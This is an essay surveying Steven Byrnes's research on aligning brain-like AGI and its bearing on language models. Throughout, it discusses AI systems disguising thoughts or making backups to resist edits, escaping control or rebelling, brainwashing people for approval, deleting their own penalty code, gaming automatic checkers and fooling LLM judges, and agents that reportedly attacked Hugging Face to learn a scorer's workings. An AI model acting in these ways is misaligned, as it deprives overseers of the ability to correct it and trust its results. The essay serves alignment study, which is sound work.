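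A later critic made a similar point about the body. Newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting bodily signals that much older circuits control, so the thought of a dangerous man with a weapon can trigger an ancient fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he asked for evidence that this mechanism gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts. The wiring experiments might provide such evidence.

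Byrnes and the shard theorists also disagree about what makes affection last. In CHAI's example, you enjoy your friend's smile, and learning generalises from there. Byrnes thinks that kind of generalisation soon wears off if no reward supports it. If seeing a spider were unpleasant but knowing about one had no effect on reward, you could feel better by closing your eyes, and you would soon learn that unseen spiders don't matter. Similarly, if only visible smiles brought reward, you should gradually stop caring about friends you can't see. In Byrnes's account, affection lasts because a predictor responds to the thought of a distant friend and triggers a real reward.

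A defender of the simpler view can answer that the brain doesn't unlearn kindness because people in almost any community respond well to it. This explains politeness well, but it is less able to explain why the nurse in the blizzard comforts her dying daughter when nobody will ever know, unless habits of kindness fade more slowly than Byrnes thinks. His evidence that they fade quickly is that people seldom do something ten times if it is miserable and embarrassing every time, but love for a daughter may not work the same way.

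## Two designs for a safe brain-like AGI and their faults

If Byrnes is roughly right about social instincts, programmers could try to build something like them into an AGI. He calls this design social-instinct AGI. They could also skip the instincts and put a desire of their choosing directly into the system, a design he calls controlled AGI. He has had both ideas since at least 2022, as he explains in *My AGI safety research*.

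Both designs are for a team that has a ruthless brain-like AGI in its laboratory and wants to know what code to write instead. Byrnes assumes that other groups will have AGIs within a year or two, and that any attempt to pause AI development has already failed.

### Planting a desire

Byrnes published the procedure for controlled AGI in March 2023, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. As the title suggests, he didn't claim that the plan was good, only that it was the least bad one he knew. It has four steps:

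1. Train the AGI until it understands ordinary human concepts, including "human flourishing".
2. Find the pattern of activity in its network that represents this concept.
3. Edit the critic so that it gives this pattern a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.
4. Let the AGI keep learning about the world, but limit how much its desires can change.

To show why this might work, Byrnes imagines that the person you most admire tells you the moon is wonderful, and you come to love it too. You might volunteer for a moon mission, and you would certainly want to stop someone from blowing the moon up. People often attach value to things like the moon, even though it makes little sense to call something good when it isn't a plan or a state of the world. In Byrnes's simplest model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so loving the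 moon makes every thought that involves it more attractive. He hopes that an AGI could come to love human flourishing in the same way.

Timing is the main difficulty in the first step. The AGI has to understand flourishing before programmers can edit how much it values flourishing, but by then it may also understand that they intend to change it. It could make backup copies or learn to disguise its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there will be a period when it understands flourishing well enough but can't yet resist. Programmers could keep it in a sealed environment until then, or at first have it learn only by predicting what it watches.

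To find the AGI's concept of human flourishing, programmers could show it videos and record which neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing". But those neurons might instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. The programmers would have to check when else the neurons are active and what they connect to. They would also need the AGI to understand that the real world matters and videos don't, which might require some training in a robot body. That would take time, and competitors might skip it.

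Helpfulness would be even harder to find than flourishing. The programmers would need to record the AGI's neurons while it was being sincerely helpful, but an AGI that was only pretending to be helpful would behave the same way.

The third step could leave the AGI incompetent. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. The thought of recharging its battery then has a value of 0. If the AGI thinks of recharging in order to help people flourish, and flourishing gets half the weight in that thought, the thought has a value of 5. An AGI with unlimited foresight could work this way, but a real one probably needs to value useful habits without working out their purpose every time. Brains seem to do this by passing some of a goal's value to whatever helps achieve it. If the AGI does the same, it will eventually value many things besides flourishing, and on reflection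 it might prefer one of them to flourishing. Byrnes's only reassurance is that a means usually gets less value than the end it serves.

An AGI could also try to fool itself into believing that people are flourishing. Byrnes doesn't expect this, because the AGI would judge that plan by its current desires. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. In the comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment*, a reader objected that people do this constantly. Some bodybuilders inject oil to look muscular, and people who say they value peace and harmony often just avoid conflict. If someone points out the mistake, they judge the correction by the same shallow desire and reject it. Byrnes answered that the reader had combined three different problems, and that a bodybuilder may never have wanted real muscle. The objection still makes the second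 step more important, because if programmers attach the value to a shallow version of flourishing, the AGI will have a reason to resist correction.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) was more hopeful. It described Byrnes's plan as one of two that were more specific and practical than the rest, though it said plenty could go wrong. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, mainly because of the fourth step.

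### When the concept changes

An AGI learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and it also learns to like or dislike things. Programmers could limit how its likes and dislikes change, to protect the desire they planted. But they couldn't stop it from learning facts without making it useless, and new facts can change what a concept means to the AGI even if it values the concept as much as before.

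Suppose the AGI's concept of flourishing has two parts, feeling good and choosing one's own life, and each has a weight of 0.5. Later, after the AGI has read a great deal of neuroscience, the weights shift to 0.8 and 0.2. With made-up scores for two kinds of life, this happens:

| Kind of life | Feels good | Freely chosen | Match to "flourishing" before | Match afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good life | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
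| Permanent drugged bliss | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The AGI now prefers to drug everyone, although nobody has touched the value it attaches to flourishing.

Byrnes calls this the problem of concept extrapolation, and considers it the main danger of planting a desire. In the world the AGI learned from, the parts of a concept usually go together, but new technology or a better understanding can separate them. He asks, for example, whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. The answer depends on which associations of "helpful" matter most. A person would think about the case from several angles and notice how each one felt, but an AGI without social instincts would have no such feelings. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that have no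 value attached, and become indifferent to people.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains why this danger is easy to underestimate. "Human flourishing" is partly another way of saying "good", so we use our own moral sense to judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing. The concept therefore seems to extend correctly to any case we can think of, but the AGI would have only its learned associations to judge by.

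Programmers could try to give the AGI a precise desire instead of a vague one. The desire would have to stay precise in any future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other AGIs. Byrnes knows of no desire that meets all three conditions.

Researchers disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect a changed concept to lead to human extinction, and others expect a future that is merely worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first group, because he thinks many of our ideas about what is good rest on confusions that a better understanding would clear up. He admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

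He also worries that no person or animal has ever had a mind that works like a controlled AGI's, so nobody can draw on experience to guess what else might go wrong.

### Which instincts to copy

To build a social-instinct AGI, programmers would write a reward function that leads it to develop good desires, without changing those desires directly. Byrnes's fullest account of how to do this is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), which follows four months of work on the question. He warns that many of the ideas are new to him and need much more scrutiny.

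He would copy only some human instincts, leaving out those that nobody needs in an AGI, such as the ones behind teenage angst and bloodlust. He would keep Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant, and Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. He would leave out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them. In the formula for the compassion and spite circuit, this means always keeping *F* above zero, so the AGI never regards anyone as an enemy. It could still oppose a bully out of concern for the victims.

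Byrnes thinks people recognise other people's feelings partly by using their own, so an AGI that never felt anger or spite might be bad at noticing them in others. He suggests giving it a little spite, perhaps only during training, or finding another way for it to recognise feelings. One reader doubted that friendly and hostile tendencies would stay separate, arguing that whatever leads a system to form alliances will also tend to lead it to form rivalries, more so as it becomes more capable.

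An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as good as possible, so it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or even replace humanity with some material that feels pleasure more efficiently. Byrnes calls this "ruthless bliss-maxxing". Approval Reward should work against it, as it does in people, through pride and respect for what others want. Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of the two combined harder still.

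To make these rewards work, programmers would need three things:

- **Concepts of human feelings that the reward function can read.** The AGI could have emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others, as people do. Alternatively, programmers could let it watch people for a long time, then find and label the concepts it has formed. Byrnes currently leans towards labelling.
- **A way to make the AGI apply these concepts to people.** Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and voices, and an extra reward could encourage the AGI to pay attention to people. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans only, and rely on humans to want animals treated well.
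- **Experience of people.** Videos could teach sympathy but not a wish for approval, because nobody in a video is judging the AGI. For that it needs live conversations, in which someone sets it a problem and is pleased with the answer. Programmers could choose whose approval counts, unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

This is still far from a training plan. Byrnes thinks the labelling would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has, and he doesn't know whether the fragments that exist would be enough.

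### Whether the instincts would survive power

A social-instinct AGI might care about the wrong things. If its detectors miss people, it could be as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria. If they respond too easily, it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. What it cares about can also change after training. Some people start to care about bees after reading a blog post, and people sometimes stop caring about someone because caring has become unpleasant.

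At the end of 2025, Byrnes worried most that human instincts may have good effects only at human speed, in a human society, where nobody is vastly more powerful than the rest. An AGI might need these conditions for as long as it runs, not only during training.

Byrnes argues with himself about this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The pessimist in the dialogue points out that an AGI that wants admiration could get more of it by brainwashing people. The pessimist adds that Byrnes's own honesty seems to depend on fear, because he pictures someone catching him when he is tempted to lie. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would hold it back.

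The optimist replies that Byrnes also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. This suggests he cares more about being an honest person than about what others think of him. People can even want to look good to a cartoon character, which they can't achieve by brainwashing the character. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

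Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power but don't develop automatically. Lee is a weak example, because he still depended on ministers, soldiers and foreign governments, whereas a superintelligence might not depend on anyone. The point about honesty is stronger, but it comes from one man's account of his own mind, and he has never been able to lie without any risk.

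Sympathy could also outweigh respect for norms gradually. An AGI that wants bliss for everyone but respects social norms might slowly change the norms until people accept bliss. The optimist answers that the AGI's respect for norms could include noticing and opposing this drift. He adds that a very weak Sympathy Reward does nothing and a very strong one overwhelms everything else, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without taking over. Byrnes doesn't consider this argument airtight. One possible flaw is that, as the reward gets stronger, it may become dangerous before it becomes useful, in which case no strength would work.

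*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether programmers need to give an AI human-like motives. On this view, the AI's motives can be strange as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a real chance to do something dangerous. But the essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives happen to allow.

Another objection, from a reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, is that Byrnes attributes too much to instincts. The reader argues that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, though they had the same instincts as we do. On this view, concern for strangers and animals came later, through culture and deliberate reasoning. If so, programmers would also have to decide what culture a social-instinct AGI grows up in, and Byrnes has said much less about that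 than about its drives.

### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes used to see the two designs as separate. In 2025 he realised that they lie on a spectrum, from desires that the reward function keeps shaping to desires that it hardly shapes.

In an ordinary RL agent, the critic keeps adjusting until it closely predicts the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may end up wanting to kidnap people's families to get good ratings. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. The obvious remedy is to stop the adjustments at some point, but then the desires stay fixed while the AGI's concepts and the world change, which he calls under-sculpting. Controlled AGI is near the under-sculpting end, since programmers plant a desire once and then block most changes to it.

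A simple time limit on the adjustments wouldn't work. In many statistical problems, a program learns the general pattern first and the errors in the data later, so stopping early helps. But Byrnes expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people visibly get annoyed when they catch the AGI misleading them. Stopping early would then preserve the desire not to get caught.

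The AGI may also limit the changes itself by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants, much as people refuse addictive drugs. That would help if its desires were already good, but it would also protect bad desires from its programmers. It is hard to predict which desires an AGI would protect, because that depends on which ones it happened to acquire first.

According to Byrnes, human social instincts are somewhere in the middle of the range because the predictor that recognises people learns only when a person is present, but also responds to thoughts of absent people. This may be why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when they could get away with it.

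One reader objected that the terms "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" suggest a safe middle, when an AGI could have both problems at once. That seems right, since an AGI could exploit errors in one part of its reward function while a desire that came from another part became outdated. Byrnes has written that "the whole spectrum stinks", so he doesn't favor the middle either.

For a while, he kept switching between approaches because each seemed to fail one way or the other. He now thinks that if programmers have to choose, they should mostly let the AGI's desires keep changing, as human desires do, and rely on its foresight to preserve what it cares about. This seems sensible only if its desires are good by the time it can protect them.

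### A reward that depends on thoughts

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a new field of reward function design to fill a gap he sees in RL research. The field would study which desires an agent develops under different reward functions and look for functions that lead to good desires. Byrnes wants dozens of new ideas beyond the few that exist. He also wants a language for describing innate drives, in which a programmer could write a proposal and see at a glance why it should work.

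He already distinguishes reward functions that depend on what the agent is thinking from those that don't. The sketch below shows a very simplified version of each kind and leaves out Approval Reward.

```
# Behaviorist: uses only outward events
def reward(events):
    if events.caught_lying:
        return -10
    if events.supervisor_pleased:
        return 1
    return 0

# Non-behaviorist: also reads the AGI's thoughts
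def reward(thought, senses):
    if person_in_view(senses):
        reader.learn(thought, visible_feelings(senses))
    return reader.estimate(thought)
```

Here `reader` is a small program that learns to estimate how the person in a thought feels, from −1 for misery to +1 for joy, and returns 0 if the thought isn't about a person.

Suppose the AGI secretly deletes a colleague's work to free up storage, and she will never learn who did it. The behaviorist function returns 0, so the AGI has no reason to avoid doing it again. Under the other function, when the AGI thinks of her discovering the loss, `reader` might estimate −0.8, which becomes the reward even though she is at home. `reader` doesn't learn from the episode because she is out of view, so repeated secret harm doesn't train it to estimate that absent people feel nothing.

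Byrnes makes the same point with a thought experiment in which a supernatural being offers to buy his wife a bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. He would refuse, because believing that they had suffered would be as unpleasant as stubbing a toe. He first thought the important part was that his compassion had stopped updating. In July 2026 he decided he had overstated this, since stopping the updates by itself leads to things like phobias. It matters more that the reward depends on what he believes has happened to the aliens.

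Rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking aren't automatically safe. Curiosity is one example, and Byrnes believes it makes an AGI more dangerous. The function in the sketch has an obvious flaw, because the AGI could earn reward by daydreaming about happy people or by never thinking about anyone it had hurt. An AGI might also learn to think in ways that `reader` misinterprets, which is why many safety researchers advise against training a system on readings of its thoughts. In February 2026, Byrnes published what he called a "highly contingent" defence of the practice.

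### An AGI that wants to be right

Even a perfect method for giving an AGI good motives would leave the question of which motives to choose. Byrnes wants motives that programmers could produce, that people would accept, and that would lead within months to protection against other groups' AGIs. An AGI that safely cures cancer fails the last condition, because another group could still release a ruthless AGI.

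He has considered asking an AGI to solve a single technical problem, but can't think of one whose solution would be enough. He is more confident that an AGI acting on its own to prevent dangerous rivals would succeed. But it would almost certainly escape human control and decide the future itself, so its idea of a good future would have to be exactly right.

The option Byrnes currently likes best is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, try to work out how the world could survive superintelligence, and tell people its conclusions whether or not they wanted to hear them, which is also Byrnes's own job. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the others seem even worse.

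This design depends on an AGI that takes pride in being honest. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something, which he calls person-first and desire-first. In the person-first route, Bob might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine. In the desire-first route, Bob might love the taste of wine, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud to be like them.

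The person-first route seems to put honesty at risk. If programmers make the AGI want the approval of a man called Hugh, who values honesty, it will find that seeming honest pleases Hugh just as much as being honest. On the desire-first route, the AGI would start with an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. It would come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty.

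Byrnes is still unsure how one part of this process works. It seems to need some kind of "cross-talk", in which the AGI's own delight in an idea affects how it imagines another person feeling about that idea. If the cross-talk comes from a mistaken belief that others share the AGI's interests, a clever AGI would correct the mistake and the pride might disappear. Byrnes leans towards thinking it involves no false belief.

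Byrnes also acknowledges that the proposal is odd. Someone who knew AI but had never met a human would be unlikely to suggest making an AGI honest by combining a wish for approval with a hatred of confusion. The evidence is also thin. Many people love solving puzzles and still lie, so these motives don't always produce honesty. Byrnes concedes that he may like the idea of an AGI like himself because it feels familiar.

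Even if the plan worked, people might ignore the AGI, especially if it recommended something drastic. It could first earn trust by making good forecasts or proving theorems. It would also need to care about the future enough to concentrate on what matters, but not so much that it would escape and act alone. Byrnes tentatively thinks this balance is possible because some people seem to have it.

One reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposed an AGI that strongly dislikes risk, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AGI would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on ruling the world, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied that even this AGI could still have reason to rebel. In his example, the AGI and everyone else will die unless someone stops a rival AGI, and a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If people follow the AGI's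 honest advice less than 50% of the time, rebellion is the safer choice.

The reader said people could let the AGI carry out its own plans, so its advice would nearly always take effect. The reader conceded that the proposal fails if humans can't stay safe even then. Byrnes replied that an AGI with that much freedom wouldn't need to rebel, because it could leave. The reader countered that such an AGI would value a fixed payment just as much however rich it became, so people's offers would still matter to it.

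### Corrigibility

Many safety researchers would rather build a corrigible AGI, one that accepts correction from people and helps them achieve their goals without manipulating them. Byrnes raised a basic difficulty with this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026). People's goals are partly undecided and easy to change, and it's hard to find a principled difference between advising someone and manipulating them.

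Suppose a student asks an AGI whether to become a doctor or a musician. The AGI can predict that she will choose medicine if it talks about patients first, and music if it talks about concerts first. She would be happy with either choice afterwards. The AGI can't decide what to say just by following an instruction to help her get what she wants, because what she wants depends on what it says. A human adviser has the same problem, but usually can't predict the effect of each sentence. So corrigibility may seem like a simple idea only because we picture people as having fixed goals that others either respect or tamper with.

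One reader of a draft suggested that corrigibility may be a natural part of any general intelligence. A mind that divides a large problem into smaller ones needs the parts not to interfere with each other's goals. If you need to dry your sweater to look nice tonight, the part of you working on that doesn't remove your wish to look nice, even though the wish rules out using a dryer that would shrink the sweater. Whatever prevents this interference might also show how to build a corrigible AI. One answer in the same discussion was that minds don't contain such separate parts, and that a person thinking about the sweater is more like someone looking closely at one corner of a large painting. If that is right, engineers have no agreement between parts to copy.

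A commenter on Byrnes's *Reward function design: a starter pack* (December 2025) recommended another proposal, which transforms an AI's goal so that the AI stays useful but lets people shut it down. The commenter noted that the AI would have to choose actions based on their consequences and really pursue its reward. The second condition puts this proposal towards the heavily shaped end of Byrnes's range, where errors in the reward function do the most damage. Being able to shut an AI down also doesn't determine what it may say to people while it is running.

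In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives further reasons to prefer his truth-seeking AGI. An AGI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. An AGI that takes pride in being helpful may still flatter, because most people don't think it's kind to keep pressing a disagreement. Some researchers hope that a nearly corrigible AI would help people fix its remaining faults, but Byrnes considers this wishful thinking and doesn't see how it applies to brain-like AGI. He concludes that corrigibility is harder to achieve and less useful.

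An AGI that flatters people could still do valuable work if they can check the results. Byrnes objects that no such work would stop other groups' AGIs in time, so his conclusion depends on his forecast of a very fast takeoff. If people had ten years instead of a few months, a flattering assistant whose work they could check would look much better.

The problem of manipulation also applies to the AGI Byrnes prefers. It would talk to people about their most important decisions, and it could probably convince them of almost anything. Honesty would limit what it could say, but it would still choose which truths to emphasise. Byrnes hopes human-like instincts would lead it to choose roughly as a decent person would.

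### Work that remains

Byrnes ends his introductory series with a list of eight open problems, which covers much of what these designs lack. Controlled AGI needs a principled way for the AGI to refine a concept when it meets a case like the fundamentalist's. Proofs about what the concepts in a learned network mean would also help. The AGI's desires are defined in terms of those concepts, so the proofs would show what it is really trying to do, though Byrnes thinks such proofs may be impossible.

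Another item on the list is a huge, public, human-readable store of human knowledge, which programmers could compare with the AGI's model of the world. Byrnes thinks there is about a 50% chance that developers wouldn't use it or would gain little from it. He also wants an easy-to-use sealed environment, because an AGI that starts without knowledge will behave erratically at first and may make dangerous plans before its desires have taken shape.

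His own next project is about personality. Some people grow up to care about the truth, while others mostly tell people what they want to hear. He thinks genes explain much of this difference by making some innate drives stronger than others. If he could work out which drives lead to which kind of adult, programmers would know better what to put in the reward function. One reader who had looked into the subject warned that he might find nothing, because little research connects personality to particular genes or brain circuits.

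## What carries over to language models

If LLMs become AGI first, Byrnes expects little of his work to apply to them. In his July 2026 FAQ, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he excludes LLMs from his argument and calls them mostly "a different topic entirely".

Byrnes's work can apply to an AI that resembles the brain in only some ways. When an early reader of his introductory series asked what would make an algorithm brain-like for his purposes, he answered that the most important thing is probably whether it uses actor-critic model-based RL. If it does, there is a good chance that some of the series applies. He also thought that the signal a network learns from matters more for safety than the type of network.

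By that standard, LLMs have moved closer to his subject. Companies now train them with a lot of RL, and some have started updating them based on how people use them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. How much carries over therefore depends on both the result and the LLM.

### What each result needs

Some of Byrnes's results apply to any system that is good at finding loopholes in its reward function. Others apply only to systems that keep learning after their developers have tested them, or that have brain-like parts, such as a critic that evaluates each thought.

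| Result | What it needs | LLM trained by imitation | LLM trained heavily by RL | LLM that keeps learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exploit loopholes in a reward function | A reward function | No | Yes | Yes, if rewards guide the learning |
| Penalties for lying can teach "don't get caught" | A reward function | No | Yes | Yes, if rewards guide the learning |
| Safety inspections go out of date | Continual learning | No | No, if the weights stay fixed | Yes |
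| New knowledge changes what a goal means | Continual learning | Only within one context | Only within one context | Yes |
| Programmers can plant a desire by editing the critic | A brain-like design | No | Rarely | Only if it keeps a critic |
| Hardwired circuits can produce compassion | A brain-like design | No | Only as an idea for a reward | Only as an idea for a reward |

Planting a desire rarely carries over because an LLM in use normally has no critic. Some RL methods train a critic alongside the network, but developers usually discard it after training. Developers can still find a concept inside an LLM and strengthen it. Anthropic did this in 2024 with the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. That changed what the model wrote about, but Byrnes's proposal requires changing which plans a system prefers.

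The "no" entries for imitation assume that the LLM imitates people. In the comments on *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes notes that developers who train an LLM to imitate the reasoning of a ruthless RL agent can get a ruthless LLM, even without any reward. One reader asked whether this could happen to DeepSeek's V4, which the reader said learns from RL-trained versions of itself and gets no direct RL before release. Developers could test this by removing all visible cheating from the reasoning the model imitates, then checking whether the newly trained model still cheats.

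### Four kinds of bad behaviour

In the August post, Byrnes matches each kind of LLM training with a kind of bad behaviour. He expects imitation to reproduce human vices. His example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which he says had no RL training. It picked fights, showed jealousy and tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. He also mentions experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which an LLM trained to imitate insecure code began showing a range of human vices.

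The other three kinds of training involve people's approval or a reward. When people choose the better of two answers, the LLM learns to flatter them, as GPT-4o did. When an automatic checker gives the reward, Byrnes expects the LLM to do whatever passes the check, like a genie that grants wishes too literally. When a second LLM gives the reward, he expects the first to trick it on hard tasks, where the judge is easily confused. But he doesn't expect the first LLM to be too literal, because the judge roughly understands what the developers meant.

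Byrnes's analysis of brain-like AGI helps with flattery, loopholes and trickery, but not with Sydney's jealousy. When a reader asked why Byrnes treats approval from people and approval from an LLM separately, he answered that the tricks that work on people don't exactly match the ones that work on LLMs. Another reader grouped flattery, loopholes and trickery as one problem, a system learning to satisfy a flawed overseer, and that simpler grouping is enough to decide what carries over to language models.

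The scheme has other weaknesses. Another reader pointed out that imitation doesn't explain why Sydney behaved so much worse than other chatbots of the time, which had also learned from human text. Byrnes was also explaining examples he already knew, and he warns that he relies on other people's reports of how LLMs behave. A fairer test would be to train copies of one base model with different kinds of reward, then ask people who don't know which copy is which to sort them by their faults.

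Byrnes makes one prediction that such a test could check. He has heard that companies now use a mixture of automatic checkers and LLM judges. If so, he expects the resulting LLM to work out from context which kind of grader it faces, then look for loopholes if the grader is a checker or try to fool it if it is a judge.

Byrnes agrees that imitation seems the safest of these methods. But he says that in mid-2024, when companies still relied mostly on imitation, they found their models less capable than they wanted and added more of the other kinds of training. If he is right, commercial pressure is moving LLMs towards the part of the table where his work applies.

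### How a little RL could matter

Byrnes still thinks RL with automatic checkers explains only a small part of what LLMs do. The notes to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* call it a "thin layer" of consequentialism, but that could be enough to make an LLM cheat.

Developers often penalise an LLM during RL for moving too far from the model they started with. In the idealised case, the result is

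new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β)

where *r* is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to any answer that passes, honest or not, and 0 to the rest. RL then multiplies the probabilities of honest solutions and successful cheats by the same factor. With made-up numbers, and a penalty weak enough to make that factor 10,000 relative to failures, this happens:

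| Task | Honest success before RL | Successful cheat before RL | Total success after RL | Share of successes that are cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.02% | 99.96% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 67% | 99.5% |

RL can contribute little to an LLM's abilities and still determine whether it cheats. The LLM looks almost perfectly honest on the easy task but succeeds mostly by cheating on the hard one, because RL had almost no honest solutions to strengthen there. By the measure Byrnes proposed for comparing imitation with RL, the improvement on the hard task is only about 12 bits.

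This might also explain why people have such different impressions of the same models. The interviewer was surprised that Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. Someone who mostly gives an LLM tasks it can do honestly would see little cheating. The calculation leaves out that an LLM may carry habits between tasks, so cheating could spread from hard tasks to easy ones, or honesty from easy tasks to hard ones.

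A stronger penalty would reduce both the cheating and the success rate. In his FAQ, Byrnes discusses a similar penalty for straying from what a system saw in training. He expects it to work but also to suppress the original ideas that people want from RL agents, so he thinks developers would gradually weaken it.

Developers could instead use a better grader. One reader of the FAQ argued that a capable LLM judge, with full records of what the agent did and perhaps some access to its thoughts, should be able to catch cheating more easily than the agent can hide it. Byrnes doubted this and cited an experiment with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo in over 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponents played Go badly but had learned to make KataGo blunder.

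Byrnes also argued that a brain-like AGI would invent concepts the judge had never encountered. He compared this to asking an LLM trained only on text from before 1930 about the ethics of running a meme account. But he thinks LLMs mostly stay within concepts that people already have, so this argument hardly applies to them. If he is right about that, it is more reasonable to hope for good judges for LLMs than for brain-like AGI.

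### Agents that went after a scorer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They apparently did so more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers. Byrnes cites this attack, and similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, as examples of a literal genie.

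The agents' apparent motive fits his explanation well. Human hackers usually want money, secrets or fame, and few would break into a company to learn how a test is scored. An agent that was rewarded for high scores has a more obvious reason to care about the scorer.

Other explanations are possible. In a cyber evaluation, agents are supposed to attack things, so some of them may have misjudged which targets were allowed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes evaluations that Anthropic had set up wrongly, which suggests the set-up was partly responsible for those breaches. LLMs are also trained on a great deal of text about hacking, so they could have learned the methods by imitation, whatever led them to use those methods.

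About 500 agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face. If RL had given all of them the same ruthless interest in the score, one might expect more to have joined. But some may have had no opportunity, and agents running on the same model can behave differently after reading different messages.

The agents had been exchanging messages and files on an unauthorised board. A reader of Byrnes's August post argues that the board gave the agents an improvised memory and turned their short-term goal of solving tasks into a longer-term one. The reader adds that much of the incident took place during RL training, so the agents may also have been learning from it. The reader gives no source for these claims. If the claims are right, a group of LLM agents acquired something like continual learning by accident, and results from the middle rows of the table would start to apply.

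The incident is moderate evidence that RL makes LLMs look for loopholes. Developers could isolate the effect of RL by running the same evaluation, in a properly sealed environment, on one model before and after its RL training. The agents didn't have to choose between their score and someone's life, so the attack is much weaker evidence for Byrnes's larger claim that a brain-like AGI wouldn't care whether people live or die.

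### What memory does to an LLM's goals

Seth Herd, who works with Byrnes at the Astera Institute, applies neuroscience to LLMs directly. He studied human thought for about 23 years using neural network models of the brain. Herd compares current LLMs to people who can't remember their experiences and have little ability to plan or control themselves. He thinks adding these abilities to LLMs could produce AGI.

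In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025), Herd considers how memory would affect an LLM agent's goals. He compares current agents to patients with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but can't learn a job from experience. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give agents memory. But what an agent learns can change how it applies its goals. A child who discovers that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without becoming any kinder. Similarly, an agent that is supposed to help people might conclude that some AIs count as people and store that conclusion. Its goal would still be to help people, but it would now try to help those AIs too.

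This resembles the problem of concept extrapolation in controlled AGI, but Herd's version needs only a goal that depends on a concept and a way to remember a new belief about that concept, not a critic or a reward function.

Memory also makes rare mistakes matter more. Suppose an agent reaches a harmful conclusion in one task out of 10,000, and its copies do 1,000 tasks a day between them. Without memory, a harmful conclusion affects one task about every ten days. If the copies share a memory and nobody checks it, one harmful conclusion can affect every later task.

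How well developers can check depends on the kind of memory. Herd describes three:

- summaries that the agent keeps in its context
- a database of past events, from which it retrieves what seems relevant
- further training that changes its weights

Developers can read and delete written notes, which makes them much easier to inspect than a brain-like AGI's memory. Developers can't read changed weights the same way, so further training comes closest to the problem Byrnes describes. Even readable notes can be hard to judge. A note about where to file reports is harmless, but one about how to avoid interruptions could teach an agent to avoid supervision.

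Byrnes's FAQ describes a related danger that depends on the agent continuing to receive rewards while it works. In most model-based RL, a part of the reward function that has never produced a reward or penalty doesn't affect what the agent currently wants. For example, a programmer might include a penalty for injuring people, but an agent that has never injured anyone has no learned reason to keep that penalty. If it understood its own code well enough, it might delete the penalty for some other reason. This danger doesn't apply to an LLM with fixed weights, because it doesn't learn from rewards during use, but it could apply to one that learns by RL on the job.

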